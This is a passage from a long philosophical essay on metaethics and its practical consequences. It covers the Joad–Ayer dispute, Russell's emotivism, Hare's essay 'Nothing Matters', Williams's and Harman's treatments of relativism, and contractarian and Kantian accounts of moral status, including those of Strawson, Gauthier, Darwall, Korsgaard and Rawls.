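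C. E. M. Joad took his side. The Philosopher's *C. E. M. Joad* (2015) describes Joad as the most famous philosopher in wartime Britain and a moral realist, who held that goodness, truth and beauty are absolute and independent of the mind. He argued that once people call all moral talk meaningless, they have no basis for saying that democracy is better than fascism. He expanded the charge in *A Critique of Logical Positivism* (1950), where he warned of the doctrine's effect on the young. Reviewing the book in The Spectator's *About It and About* (1950), C. E. Vulliamy took Joad to believe that nobody can behave decently without a conscious share in the supernatural. Vulliamy answered that ordinary people have no time for metaphysics and are mostly decent anyway, which is much like what Bayle had said about Christians and their principles.

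Joad was right that Ayer couldn't say democracy is objectively better than fascism. But Ayer could still condemn fascism as fiercely as he liked, since on his theory calling it wrong is a way of condemning it. Joad also had to show that people condemn things less strongly once they stop believing that their condemnation has an objective basis, and the accusers had almost no evidence for that. "Oxonian" relied on three days of impressions. Nothing in Time's account suggests that he knew whether the young men had read Ayer, let alone whether readers of Ayer were more drawn to Mosley than other students were. Ayer's book was by then twelve years old, and he had left Oxford for London the year before. There were also fascists at Oxford before the book was published. In May 1933, The Spectator reported that Mosley had come to a university, evidently Oxford, to open a Fascist Society, which soon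 had over seventy members.

Individual cases don't help Joad either. Ayer had supported the Republicans in Spain, joined the Welsh Guards when war broke out and later helped to organise the French resistance from London. Joad believed in objective goodness, yet a court had fined him earlier in 1948 for travelling by train without a ticket. Two people are too few to show how such beliefs generally affect conduct, but the accusers relied on examples no better than these.

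Time wrote that Ayer paid little heed to the quarrel, but he did answer it in a letter that the magazine printed on 10 July. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents the letter as a reply to Joad, though by the dates it gives, Joad's article came out three weeks later. Ayer pointed out that he had separated statements of fact from statements of value, so the fascists were the ones committing a fallacy when they derived values from alleged facts. He added that fascists had tended to like metaphysics, which he rejected. The first point is fair against someone who uses a theory of race to infer who should rule, but it applies equally to a democrat who infers from human nature that everyone should vote. The second point is only guilt by association, which Ayer himself was complaining about.

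Joad also argued that Ayer's philosophy could deal with individual fascists but not with fascism as a system of ideas. Ayer had less to say to this. In his autobiography he conceded that his philosophical methods had been unsuited to political concepts such as the common good. He didn't think this mattered much in practice, because he believed most people in Britain already had the right political principles and needed better ways of acting on them.

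In *A cricket game, a train ticket and a vacuum to be filled*, Tuboly (2020) reports that Ayer said he knew who had written the article, and that the writer's reasons had nothing to do with philosophy. This is Ayer's own account, and he was the one accused. The charge could also be true even if it was made from spite. Tuboly traces the quarrel to a deeper disagreement about what philosophy is for. According to Vulliamy's review, Joad thought philosophy should make people better as well as discover the truth. Anyone who expects this of philosophy will see a theory that recommends no values as a failure, even if it does no harm.

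### Russell and wanton cruelty

Russell believed in Moore's objective goodness until 1913, but in 1935 he published an emotivist theory of his own, a year before Ayer. On this theory, "X is good" means "Would that everyone desired X!", which expresses a wish rather than reporting one. Moore had convinced him that moral truths would require a property unlike anything in science, and he no longer believed it existed. In 1954 he published an attempt at a less subjective ethics, based on the kinds of effects that people generally approve of, but within a month he was declaring his complete agreement with Ayer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Humean Wobble*. He later wrote that any ethical system claiming to be objective depends on a concealed ethical premise, which nobody can prove to a person who disputes it.

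Yet Russell was never comfortable with the view that values are subjective. In 1960 he wrote that he could not see how to refute the arguments for it, but could not believe that "all that is wrong with wanton cruelty is that I don't like it". He had no such difficulty with practical questions, on which he wrote and campaigned for most of his life.

Russell couldn't believe crude subjectivism, which implies that cruelty would stop being wrong if he learned to enjoy it. His own theory doesn't imply this. Someone who wishes that nobody desired cruelty can include himself in the wish, and can hope that others would stop him if he ever acquired a taste for it. Asked what is wrong with cruelty, he can point to the victim's pain, because that is what he objects to. An emotivist can even treat "cruelty is wrong only because I dislike it" as a moral opinion, and a repulsive one, since it puts the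 speaker's feelings ahead of the victim's. Simon Blackburn later built much of his expressivism on replies of this kind.

Careful subjectivists have a harder time. If cruelty is wrong because Russell would disapprove of it after learning all the facts, its wrongness is still explained by his attitudes, and he could reasonably complain that it should be explained by what cruelty does to the victim. Some of the discomfort remains even for emotivists. Like Hume, they can't say that a well-informed sadist is missing a fact about cruelty, which Russell may have wanted to say.

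Russell's inability to believe subjectivism is not an argument against it. A realist can turn it into one by saying that we are more certain that cruelty is objectively wrong than we are of any premise in the case for subjectivism, so one of those premises must be false. This is a respectable argument, but most people are certain only that cruelty is wrong, and they may never have asked themselves what makes it wrong. Even Russell, who had asked himself that for over sixty years, was certain only that it is wrong.

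### Hare and the Swiss student

Some people do conclude from the absence of objective values that they have nothing to care about. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who thought that moral judgements prescribe conduct rather than describe facts, recalls one of them in *Nothing Matters* (1972). A cheerful and religious 18-year-old from Lausanne was staying with the Hares, who had put a few French books by his bed. He read Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger* and became convinced that nothing matters. About a week into his stay, he asked for cigarettes, although he hadn't smoked before, and shut himself in his room with them, coming down only for silent meals.

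Hauskeller (2017), who dates the essay to 1957, describes how Hare talked the student out of believing that nothing matters. Hare argued that when people say something matters, they express concern about it. Concern is always somebody's concern, so to say that nothing matters is to express a lack of concern for everything. But the student's distress showed that he was concerned about many things. Hare thought the student had mistaken mattering for something that things do, as chattering is something that people do. The student despaired because he saw nothing in the world doing this, when he should have looked at what he cared about.

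Hare's diagnosis does block the inference from "there are no objective values" to "I have no reason to get up". If the student's concern for his friends and his studies never depended on a special property in them, discovering that there is no such property needn't change anything, as Hume had said about colours and apples.

But the student could accept all this and remain unhappy. Hauskeller is inclined to agree with Hare that nothing can matter except to someone, but he notes that people who say "nothing matters" usually know that they care about things, so a list of those things would not make them feel refuted. They mean something else, perhaps that their concerns make no difference in the long run, or that nothing deserves the concern they feel. It isn't obvious that the long run should trouble anyone, since the things people care about make a difference now. Hare's account of "matters"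 has no obvious room for the worry about deserving. Yet Hauskeller points out that Hare relies on something like it at the end of the essay, where he urges readers to prize things whose "true value" only those who have fought hard to reach it can see. This implies that people can fail to see value, which would be impossible if value were only a matter of what each person already cares about.

Hare also had the advantage that his student already cared about things. Someone in a deep depression may say "nothing matters" and mean it, and Hare's analysis gives him no reason to feel otherwise. It wouldn't trouble the sensible knave either, because he cares about many things but not about the heirs. The man with the stick can't use Camus to show that the beating matters to nobody, because it matters to the dog. But he can ask why he should care about what matters to the dog, and Hare could answer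 only by arguing from something the man already cares about.

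## Relativism, tolerance and blame (1947–1984)

The man with the stick might instead say that everyone beats dogs where he comes from, and that the neighbours have no business judging him by their own standards. In 1947 American anthropologists made a similar plea on behalf of whole cultures. The executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) to a United Nations commission that was preparing a declaration of human rights. Melville Herskovits wrote the text, according to the Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*. He asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings and not just set out the values of Western Europe and America.

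### The anthropologists' missing premise

Herskovits started from the premise that everyone grows up among customs that shape even their hopes and conscience, and so finds their own way of life the most desirable. Most peoples, he said, still tolerate other ways of life. But Europeans and Americans had ruled and exploited millions of people in the name of the "white man's burden". He attributed this intolerance to their economic ambitions, weapons and evangelical religion, and to their philosophers' emphasis on absolute values.

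He drew three principles from this. First, individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. Second, respect for cultural differences has scientific support, because nobody has discovered a technique for ranking cultures by quality. Third, standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code will apply less well to mankind as a whole.

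Herskovits's argument about ranking goes wrong. If nobody can show that one culture is better than another, colonisers lose a favourite excuse, that their own culture is better. But a coloniser who simply wants the land doesn't need that excuse. To argue against him, Herskovits had to add that people should leave a culture alone unless they can show that it is inferior. This is a moral claim, so on his own theory it holds only in cultures that accept it, and by his account the culture of the evangelical Europeans did not.

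Respect for a culture can also conflict with respect for the people in it. Herskovits wrote that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". This does not help a woman who objects to her society's definition. He did worry about states that oppress their citizens or conquer their neighbours, and suggested appealing to the "underlying cultural values" of their peoples. That might work where those values are peaceful, but relativism does not guarantee that they are. The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. In another declaration, it took the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its baseline and accepted a responsibility to protest when any culture denies its members the chance to realise their humanity.

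### Williams on the second "wrong"

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Interlude*, a short chapter of a book he published in 1972, called relativism "the anthropologist's heresy". He was no friend of objective ethics, but he thought the popular form of relativism was plainly inconsistent. His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The relativist holds that "right" and "wrong" can only mean "right for a given society" and "wrong for a given society".
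2. She concludes that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another.
3. If her account of "wrong" is correct, this can only mean that interfering is wrong for some given society, such as her own.
4. But she means that nobody should interfere, whatever their society's standards.
5. So she uses "wrong" in a sense that she has said it cannot have.

Williams's example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. The relativist starts from the claim that the practice was right for the Ashanti and concludes that the British should not have stopped it. But popular relativists also tend to think that a practice is right for a society if it helps that society to function. If "right" means this, they can say at most that leaving the Ashanti alone was useful to Britain. Williams doubted that it was, and this isn't what the relativists meant.

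He also thought it was unclear what counts as the survival of a society. A society can't survive without its values if they are part of what makes it the society it is, but it can survive the loss of many of them if it is just some people and their descendants. He complained that some Welsh nationalists talked as if forgetting Welsh would literally kill people. There are serious questions between these extremes, such as whether people who lose their institutions will live on without roots or hope. The answers matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to interfere, but they aren't enough to settle the decision.

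A relativist whose society values tolerance can avoid the inconsistency by claiming only that interfering is wrong by her society's standards. But then her tolerance comes from her society's values, not from her relativism, and a citizen of a warlike society can use the same theory to show that conquest is right by his society's standards. As Williams pointed out, if societies disagree about morality, their disagreements can include how to treat other societies.

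Williams asked what someone who comes across a human sacrifice should do. Cortez's soldiers in Mexico were not sensitive men, but the Aztec temples horrified them. Williams thought it would be absurd to dismiss their horror as parochial, since it showed, as their conduct often did not, that they saw the Indians as men rather than wild animals. The objection that the Spaniards had no right to be there is also a non-relative judgement, and it doesn't settle the matter, because a burglar who finds the householder trying to murder someone may surely step in. Williams was not defending the conquest, and he granted that many interventions had been ignorant and more brutal than whatever they were meant to stop.

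### Why realism doesn't settle it either

The same difficulty arises for other metaethical views. "People ought to tolerate customs they think wrong" is a first-order claim, and we usually cannot work out which first-order claims are true from a theory of what makes them true. Subjectivists may favour tolerance or crusades, depending on their attitudes, and error theorists deny that we ought to do either. Constructivists such as Korsgaard have an argument for respecting other people that, if it succeeds, also supports some tolerance. But it relies on a substantive claim about what valuing involves, as well as the claim that moral truth depends on a standpoint.

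Realism entails neither tolerance nor intolerance. The realist neighbour may think both that the man's whole village is objectively wrong about dogs and that forcing one's views on a village is objectively wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism, realists who defend tolerance can draw on the liberal tradition of Locke and John Stuart Mill. But a realist can just as consistently believe in a duty to stamp out error wherever she finds it. Her realism is a reason to criticise her only if she also assumes that she can't be mistaken, or that being right entitles her to use force.

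Tolerance in this debate means leaving people alone despite disapproving of what they do. Someone who judges a man by his village's standards, and finds that he has met them, has nothing to tolerate. So people who hope that relativism will remove their grounds for disapproving of others are hoping for something closer to indifference than to tolerance.

Relativism might still make people more tolerant without entailing that they should be. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck suggested this in 1932, in a passage quoted in *Rethinking the Relation Between Moral Relativism and Tolerance* (鍾 2021). Experimenters tested this psychological prediction much later. The philosopher David Enoch has since argued that subjectivists, at least, must compromise in moral conflicts, but his argument also relies on a moral premise.

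### Harman on Hitler and the hired killer

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought Williams had refuted only a badly stated relativism, and he offered a better one in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). His relativism is a claim about the logic of certain moral judgements and includes no rule about interfering with anyone. A dog can be large for a chihuahua but small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison. Harman argued that it likewise makes no sense to ask whether it is wrong of someone to do something except in relation to an agreement. A group has an agreement, in his sense, when its members each intend to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well, even if they have never discussed it.

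This applies only to what Harman called inner judgements, which say that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. He gave them the form

Ought(A, D, C, M),

which means roughly that, given A's motivating attitudes M and the considerations C, D is the course of action that the best reasons support for A. Normally the speaker shares the attitudes M and assumes that A does too. If A doesn't have them, the judgement misfires. Calling someone evil, or an institution unjust, carries no such assumption.

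Harman's best example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated. He grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else, and his job today is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. He would laugh if we told him he ought not to. Harman thought it would misuse language to say that it would be wrong of him to kill Ortcutt, because this implies that our moral considerations carry some weight with him. We can still say that the killing would be wrong, that such things ought not to happen, and that he is a criminal whom the police should hunt down.

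Harman thought it sounds odd, and too weak, to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, although it sounds natural to say that he was evil or that what he did was wrong. He concluded that the oddity comes from Hitler's being beyond the reach of the relevant motives, not from the size of the crime. His evidence was the case of Stalin, who also murdered millions. Someone who believes that Stalin acted in anguish, to prevent an even greater disaster, could say without oddity that it was still wrong of him.

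Harman's comparison of Stalin with Hitler is less decisive than it looks. Imagining Stalin as anguished also makes him less wicked, because he becomes someone who had competing considerations to weigh and made a terrible mistake. "It was wrong of him" suits a mistake, and it may sound too weak for Hitler because he didn't merely miscalculate. Many people also find nothing odd in saying that Hitler ought not to have done it. Harman would reply that they mean it ought not to have happened, but they may well insist that they are talking about what Hitler ought to have done.

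Harman's argument also assumes that a person's reasons come from his own goals, desires and intentions, an assumption Harman openly declined to defend. Kantians, who think reason alone can supply a motive, would say that the killer has a reason to spare Ortcutt whether he cares or not. Realists can say the same of Hume's sensible knave. On Harman's view, someone who only pretends to accept the agreement to cheat the others may or may not have a reason to stop.

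Harman offered some evidence that morality rests on agreement. Most people think a doctor must not cut up one patient and use his organs to save five others, so they evidently take the duty not to harm more seriously than the duty to help. This difference is hard to explain if morality comes from sympathy, but easy if it comes from bargaining, because everyone gains from a rule against harming, while the rich and strong would lose by a strict rule of mutual aid and would hold out for a weaker one. This ingenious account may explain how people came to hold the principle, but it doesn't show that they refer to a bargain when they apply it.

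### Condemning without reproaching

A relativist who accepts all this can still do most of what people want to do about Hitler. She can call him evil, call his regime unjust, and fight him. Harman imagined visitors from space who care nothing for human life, and said we would judge them terrible enemies to repel or even destroy. The relativist can also punish criminals, since an agreement may include provisions for dealing with outlaws. But she will find it easier to justify punishment as protection than as a response to a criminal's failure to do what he had reason to do.

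She may have to give up reproach, at least towards people who share none of the relevant motives. Telling someone "you ought to have known better" treats him as a person who could have listened. Without that, he loses social standing and becomes more like the visitors from space, or a dangerous animal. It is odd that the worst people should escape a kind of criticism that ordinary people have to put up with. Harman might say that they escape it only in the way that people beyond argument escape being argued with, which does not benefit them. He also noticed that a speaker may pretend for political reasons that somebody is beyond reach, so that nobody will listen to that person and everyone may treat him as an enemy.

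The subjectivist neighbour is within reach in this sense because he cares about the dog. If he ever kicks it, the realist can reproach him as she would anyone else. A realist who enjoyed cruelty and felt no motivation to refrain from it would be out of reach, whatever he believed about objective moral facts.

Some people who deny objective moral facts can still reproach Hitler. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, distinguished the claim that conflicting moral judgements can both be correct from the claim that different people are subject to different ultimate moral demands. He pointed out that an emotivist can accept the first claim and still apply his own principles to everybody. Such an emotivist can tell Hitler what he ought to have done. In Harman's own theory, the obstacle to such reproach is his view of reasons, and a realist who shared that view would face the same obstacle.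 Harman also left open whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

The theory's most uncomfortable implications concern slavery. Harman described a society whose shared principles count against slavery once people give up the myth that slaves are subhuman, so we can say that its slave owners ought to have freed their slaves. In another society, the principles contain nothing that counts against slavery. We can call that society unjust, but Harman thought it inappropriate to say that it was wrong of the owners to own slaves. He doubted that such a society was likely, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born free, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But the owners' interests might outweigh that pressure until the slaves organised and threatened to rebel.

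Because animals cannot threaten anyone, Harman traced the objection to animal cruelty to coherence alone, since it is arbitrary to oppose cruelty to people but not to animals. He thought this explained why people's concern for animals is weak and wavering. This is a plausible description of how people behave, but it troubles many readers as an account of what the powerful owe the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the related objection that it may be prudent for people with little power to accept a bargain that has no real authority over them. Harman could answer that he was explaining slave owners' reasons, not excusing the owners. The slaves' suffering is just as bad, by our standards, whether or not they can rebel.

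### Wong's principle of justification

David Wong made the most careful attempt to get from relativism to tolerance. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, he recalls growing up Chinese American in the Midwest, where his friends' duties to their families seemed to weigh on them much more lightly than his did on him. In a 1984 book, he accepted that relativism alone does not require tolerance and added a moral premise, the justification principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it as the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed.

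Suppose one society recognises a right to free speech and another restricts the press for the good of the community. If relativism is true, each may be correct by its own standards. The first society might want to force the second to lift its restrictions, but any justification it gave would appeal to values that only its own members have to accept. Members of the second society could know all the facts, reason perfectly and still have no reason to agree. So by the justification principle, the first society should not interfere.

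This argument is valid, and it relies partly on relativism. A realist who believes that all rational, well-informed people would recognise the moral truth will think that any interference that is really right could be justified to the censors. She can accept Wong's principle and still interfere more often than he would. But other realists think that a perfectly rational person could be blind to moral facts, and they would have to hold back in the same cases as the relativist. How much the principle restrains a realist therefore depends on whether she thinks argument could persuade the other side, and realists disagree about that.

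The justification principle Wong adds is already a principle of tolerance, so relativism only widens its scope. The principle must also be either true for everyone, in which case at least one moral truth isn't relative, or true only for societies that accept it, in which case it restrains only those societies. Wong derived the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist, though Wong thought a relativist might have other grounds for accepting it.

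The principle is also too strong unless other principles can outweigh it. If Harman was right about what moved Hitler, nobody could have justified to him the war against him, but that was no reason to let him win. The neighbours may be unable to justify taking the stick from a man who knows exactly how much the dog suffers and doesn't care. An exception for protecting victims would permit intervention in both cases, but it would also allow outsiders to stop a human sacrifice, the sort of interference popular relativists wanted to rule out.

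In 2006 Wong gave a different argument, that serious moral disagreement is inevitable and that one function of any morality is to help people cooperate, so every adequate morality must value peaceful, non-coercive relations with people who disagree. He called this value accommodation, and it includes learning from opponents and compromising with them as well as leaving them alone. Williams's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because Wong no longer claims that all moral standards are relative. He bases the case for accommodation on the limits he thinks human nature places on every morality, and a realist could accept it without changing any of her other views.

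## Moral status and standing without agreed moral facts (1947–2018)

In 1947, while Melville Herskovits was writing the American anthropologists' statement, UNESCO was asking thinkers around the world what human rights are based on. The anthropologist Mark Goodale writes in *Letters to the Contrary* that the statement was a revised version of a text Herskovits had sent to UNESCO.

Goodale describes UNESCO's 1947 survey on human rights in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, wanted the agency to find principles for the declaration of human rights that a UN commission was drafting. In March and April, UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires, and about sixty people replied, including Gandhi and the composer Arnold Schoenberg. A committee of experts reported on the replies that summer. But most members of the commission had apparently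 never heard of the survey, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing the report or using it in the draft.

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, wrote the introduction to the replies that UNESCO published in 1949. In a passage from *Man and the State* (1951) quoted in Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, he described a meeting at which someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why". In the philosopher V. Bradley Lewis's retelling, Maritain gives this answer himself. The vote on the Universal Declaration in December 1948 is firmer evidence of agreement, since no state voted against it, although eight abstained.

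The survey is much weaker evidence. In 2005 a political theorist told Goodale that the survey had proved that every culture shares the principles of human rights. Goodale searched the archives and concluded that the claim was implausible. He found 22 replies that UNESCO had not published, as well as letters from people who refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. The critic Herbert Read replied that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale.

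Even unanimous agreement would not justify the rights on the list, because people can agree on something false, or on wording that they each interpret differently. Maritain cared a good deal about the "why". In a text in Oasis Center's *Honouring truth to live together*, he suggests that people who justify their practical convictions with conflicting philosophies may share simple, natural moral perceptions, which improve as conscience progresses. This is a realist explanation of the agreement, but an anti-realist could say instead that people agreed because the war had left nearly everyone afraid of the same things.

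But the people at Maritain's meeting had given each other social standing. They argued, compromised and reached an agreement without first settling why it was right. Later philosophers tried to explain what moral status and social standing depend on, if not objective moral facts.

### Resentment and the moral community

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, thought that standing rests on attitudes people already have and could not give up. His *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) addresses determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything people do. Some philosophers feared that nobody would deserve blame if determinism were true. One can adapt his answer to the fear that nobody deserves blame if there are no objective moral facts.

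Someone who steps on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt much more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to other people's good or ill will. Indignation is the same kind of reaction on behalf of someone else, and guilt is directed at oneself. All of them express a demand that people show one another some goodwill.

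Some excuses leave this demand for goodwill in place. "He was pushed" means that the man who trod on your hand did not lack goodwill. "He's only a child" is a reason to stop making the demand, at least in full. You may then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. You can pity or fear him, and even love him in some ways, but you can't resent him. You can fight or negotiate with him, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

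This describes well what it is to lose social standing. On Strawson's account, people lose it when they are incapable of ordinary relationships, for example because they are deeply delusional or never feel guilt. The subjectivist neighbour feels guilty when he hurts someone and listens when people complain, so his metaethics gives the realist no reason to treat him as someone to be managed. She might do so anyway because, as Strawson noticed, we sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults as a refuge from the strain of dealing with them. But if she is indignant with him, she still counts him as a member of the moral community.

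Strawson thought that this whole framework "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compared it to induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. We can correct particular inferences, but we never chose the practice and can't abandon it. In a later book, which McKenna and Russell quote in an essay on him, he wrote that our disposition to moral attitudes is "naturally secured" against arguments that they are unjustified in principle. If he was right, an error theorist will go on resenting people who wrong him, but this doesn't show that his resentment is justified, since people may also be unable to give up a false belief. Strawson added that even if we could choose, a rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose. This is a sensible answer to someone wondering whether to give up blame, but it won't satisfy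 an error theorist who wants to know whether anyone deserves it.

Strawson was less clear about who has moral status. He said that we demand goodwill towards everyone on whose behalf we can feel indignant, and that this means, "as we now think", all human beings. He thereby conceded that people once drew the line more narrowly. He allowed for criticism within the framework, so one can ask a slave owner why he resents an injury to his own child but not to a slave's child. If the owner has an answer that satisfies him and his friends, Strawson offers no outside standard by which they are wrong. The dog can benefit from the demand for goodwill because the neighbours are indignant on its behalf, even though nobody can make demands of it.

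### A bargain among people who don't care

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier wanted a morality that would bind even people with no goodwill. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he tried to derive it "from the non-moral premises of rational choice", in words quoted by Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* sets out the theory roughly as follows:

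1. People want to satisfy their own preferences and need take no interest in one another.
2. They can all gain by cooperating, but each gains most by cheating while the others keep their word. If they all cheat, they all do worse than if nobody had.
3. So it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others who will keep theirs.
4. The agreements to keep are those that rational people would reach from a fair starting point, where nobody has bettered himself by making someone else worse off.

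Gauthier had a formula for the terms. Let *m* be the most that a person could gain from cooperating, and *g* what she would gain from a proposed deal. Her relative concession is

(*m* − *g*) / *m*,

and the parties should choose the deal that makes the largest such concession as small as possible. Suppose two farmers can dig a well together. One could gain at most 100 and the other at most 40, and they can trade gains with each other at a fixed rate between these extremes. They should settle on 50 and 20, where each concedes half. In 2013 Gauthier gave up the idea that this is a bargain between people who each maximise their own gain. He now described them as cooperators who refuse to waste any benefit that someone could have at no cost to the others, and who maximise the smallest value of *g*/*m*. Since (*m* − *g*)/*m* is just 1 − *g*/*m*, both rules choose the same deal if they start from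 the same baseline. What changed was his idea of rationality.

This gives Gauthier an answer to Hume's sensible knave. The knave's friend would never have lent him the money if he had known the knave's character, so the knave benefits from being honest. The answer depends on people being fairly good at judging each other's character, so it doesn't apply to a knave who hides his well. Even if the knave benefited from being disposed to repay, it isn't clear why he should act on that disposition once the friend is dead and repaying only costs him money. Jean Hampton raised a related problem for Hobbes, who had also based morality on a contract. If greed or calculation prevents people from cooperating before they make the contract, it should also prevent them from keeping it.

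In Gauthier's theory, people have to qualify as partners before anyone owes them anything, so moral status depends on something very like social standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions animals, severely disabled people and the global poor among those whom such theories might exclude, because they may have too little to offer and no power to threaten anyone. Babies may be easier to include because they can be expected to have something to offer later.

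Contractarians, who base morality on this kind of bargain, have tried to extend moral status to some of those it leaves out. In the entry's example, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she grants moral status to his dog Rosko. If she agrees and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Similarly, the neighbours could refuse to deal with the man until he agrees to spare his own dog. Cohen (2016) argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that contractarians can secure enough status for many animals to require "decent treatment". But on the Rosko model, an animal is protected only if someone who cares about it has something to bargain with, so a stray that nobody likes gets no protection.

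The position of severely disabled people is similar. Lawrence Becker proposed that everyone would insure against needing lifelong care. But Gauthier's bargainers know their own condition, and those who know they are healthy have little reason to pay the same premiums as everyone else. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers replied that disabled people contribute by trusting those who look after them, which makes cooperation easier for everybody. This is probably true of many people, but not of someone too impaired to decide whether to trust. In *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, Beaudry argues that such attempts either fail to give people with severe intellectual disabilities a robust moral status or make that status derivative or contingent.

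Contractualists, such as T. M. Scanlon, avoid part of this problem by asking what people could justify to one another as equals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they start from the equal moral status of persons, so they assume much of what Gauthier wanted to prove. But Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, notes that Rawls and Scanlon both say their contract theories do not apply to animals.

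### The authority to make claims

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that moral obligation consists of demands that people have the authority to make of one another. His example is someone standing on your foot. You could tell him that pain is bad and that he is well placed to end yours. A bystander could say the same thing, and it would be a reason for anyone who could move him. Or you could demand that he get off because it is your foot. Darwall took from Strawson the idea that the usefulness of blaming someone is the wrong kind of reason to do it.

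Darwall thought that a demand, unlike a threat, treats the other person as free and able to hold himself to it. Anyone who makes a demand is therefore committed to thinking that both people can understand claims and have the authority to make them. If the realist demands that the subjectivist explain himself, she already accepts that he may demand an explanation from her. This holds whether or not he believes in objective moral facts. For anyone worried about the standing claim, this is the most useful argument in this literature, because it relies on what the realist herself accepts when she makes a demand.

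Darwall's argument is less effective against people who give orders. A master may sincerely believe that his slave ought to obey him, and that the slave can see this, without believing that the slave may give him orders in return. Darwall has to show that the master is confused and not merely wicked, and many critics doubt that he is confused. The argument also shows only what people must assume when they make demands, and that assumption may be false. A person could escape the argument by never demanding anything, although if Strawson is right, hardly anyone could live like that.

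A dog can't make demands in Darwall's sense, but he allowed that others might make them on behalf of beings who can't, as trustees do. This covers babies and dogs but doesn't settle which beings deserve a trustee. "Those who can suffer" is a natural answer, but it is based on the pain itself, not on anyone's authority to complain about it.

### Korsgaard's argument for animals

Christine Korsgaard tried to include animals from the start in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She is a Kantian, but she thinks Kant was wrong to hold that we have no duties to animals themselves. Leaving aside her account of what pain is, her argument runs roughly like this:

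1. Nothing is simply good. Whatever is good is good for someone, or some creature.
2. When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as worth pursuing, and as something that others have reason to respect.
3. They can do so only if they take themselves to matter, as beings for whom things can be good or bad.
4. Other animals are also beings for whom things can be good or bad.
5. So people who value their own good are committed to treating animals as mattering too.

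Kant would have accepted something like the third step but would have said that people matter because they are rational. Korsgaard replies that much of what we want for ourselves, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for us because we are animals. The man with the stick does not think his toothache matters only because he is rational. If he thinks others should help him because it hurts, he has no good reason to dismiss the dog's pain.

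He can avoid this conclusion by saying that his toothache matters to him because it is his, and that he asks for help without supposing that anyone owes it to him. Hume's knave thinks about money in much the same way. Korsgaard holds that people don't value their own good like this, and she may be right about most of them, since few people can be badly treated without feeling that they have a complaint. If so, her argument shows that most people are inconsistent about animals. It is much less certain that her argument shows that everyone who acts at all must value himself as she describes.

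Like Strawson, Korsgaard gives humans and dogs different roles. Rational beings can make and follow moral laws together, which gives them the standing to hold one another to account. Animals cannot, but on Korsgaard's account these laws protect them for their own sake. The account excludes beings without any experience from moral status, and a realist who thinks suffering is bad would probably draw the boundary in the same place.

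### Politics without a view on moral truth

Perhaps citizens can avoid all this, as the people in Maritain's story did. In "Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical" (1985), John Rawls proposed applying the principle of toleration to philosophy. He argued that citizens of a modern democracy will never agree about God or the nature of morality, so a theory of justice for their basic institutions should neither assert nor deny that there are objective moral truths. It should start from ideas already part of their public life, above all that society is a fair scheme of cooperation between free and equal people.

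Rawls then asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or religion. He hoped that a Catholic and an atheist could each accept the result for their own reasons, an agreement he called an overlapping consensus. Such a consensus differs from a truce, which each side would break if it grew strong enough to win. *Rationality Triumphant* points out that Rawls, unlike Gauthier, did not mean to derive a timeless account of justice from rational choice.

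Every citizen has standing in Rawls's scheme, so a subjectivist may make claims on the state and argue about its laws on the same terms as a realist. But Rawls said little to anyone who denies that people are free and equal, except that he was not writing for them. He postponed the question of severe disability by assuming that citizens can cooperate over a complete life, and he left animals to other parts of morality.

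The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity" (1992) that moral truths would be of little use in politics even if they existed. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a punishment is cruel. People worry that she will impose her own feelings on the prisoner, and a realist may reassure them that there is a fact about cruelty for her to find. But she can look for that fact only through her own beliefs, and another realist judge may believe the opposite. Without an agreed method for telling which of them is right, the prisoner's punishment depends on one person's opinion as much as it did before. A realist can reply that her judge at least tries to get something right and will therefore listen to objections, but an anti-realist judge may also listen to them if she knows she could be careless, ignorant or inconsistent.

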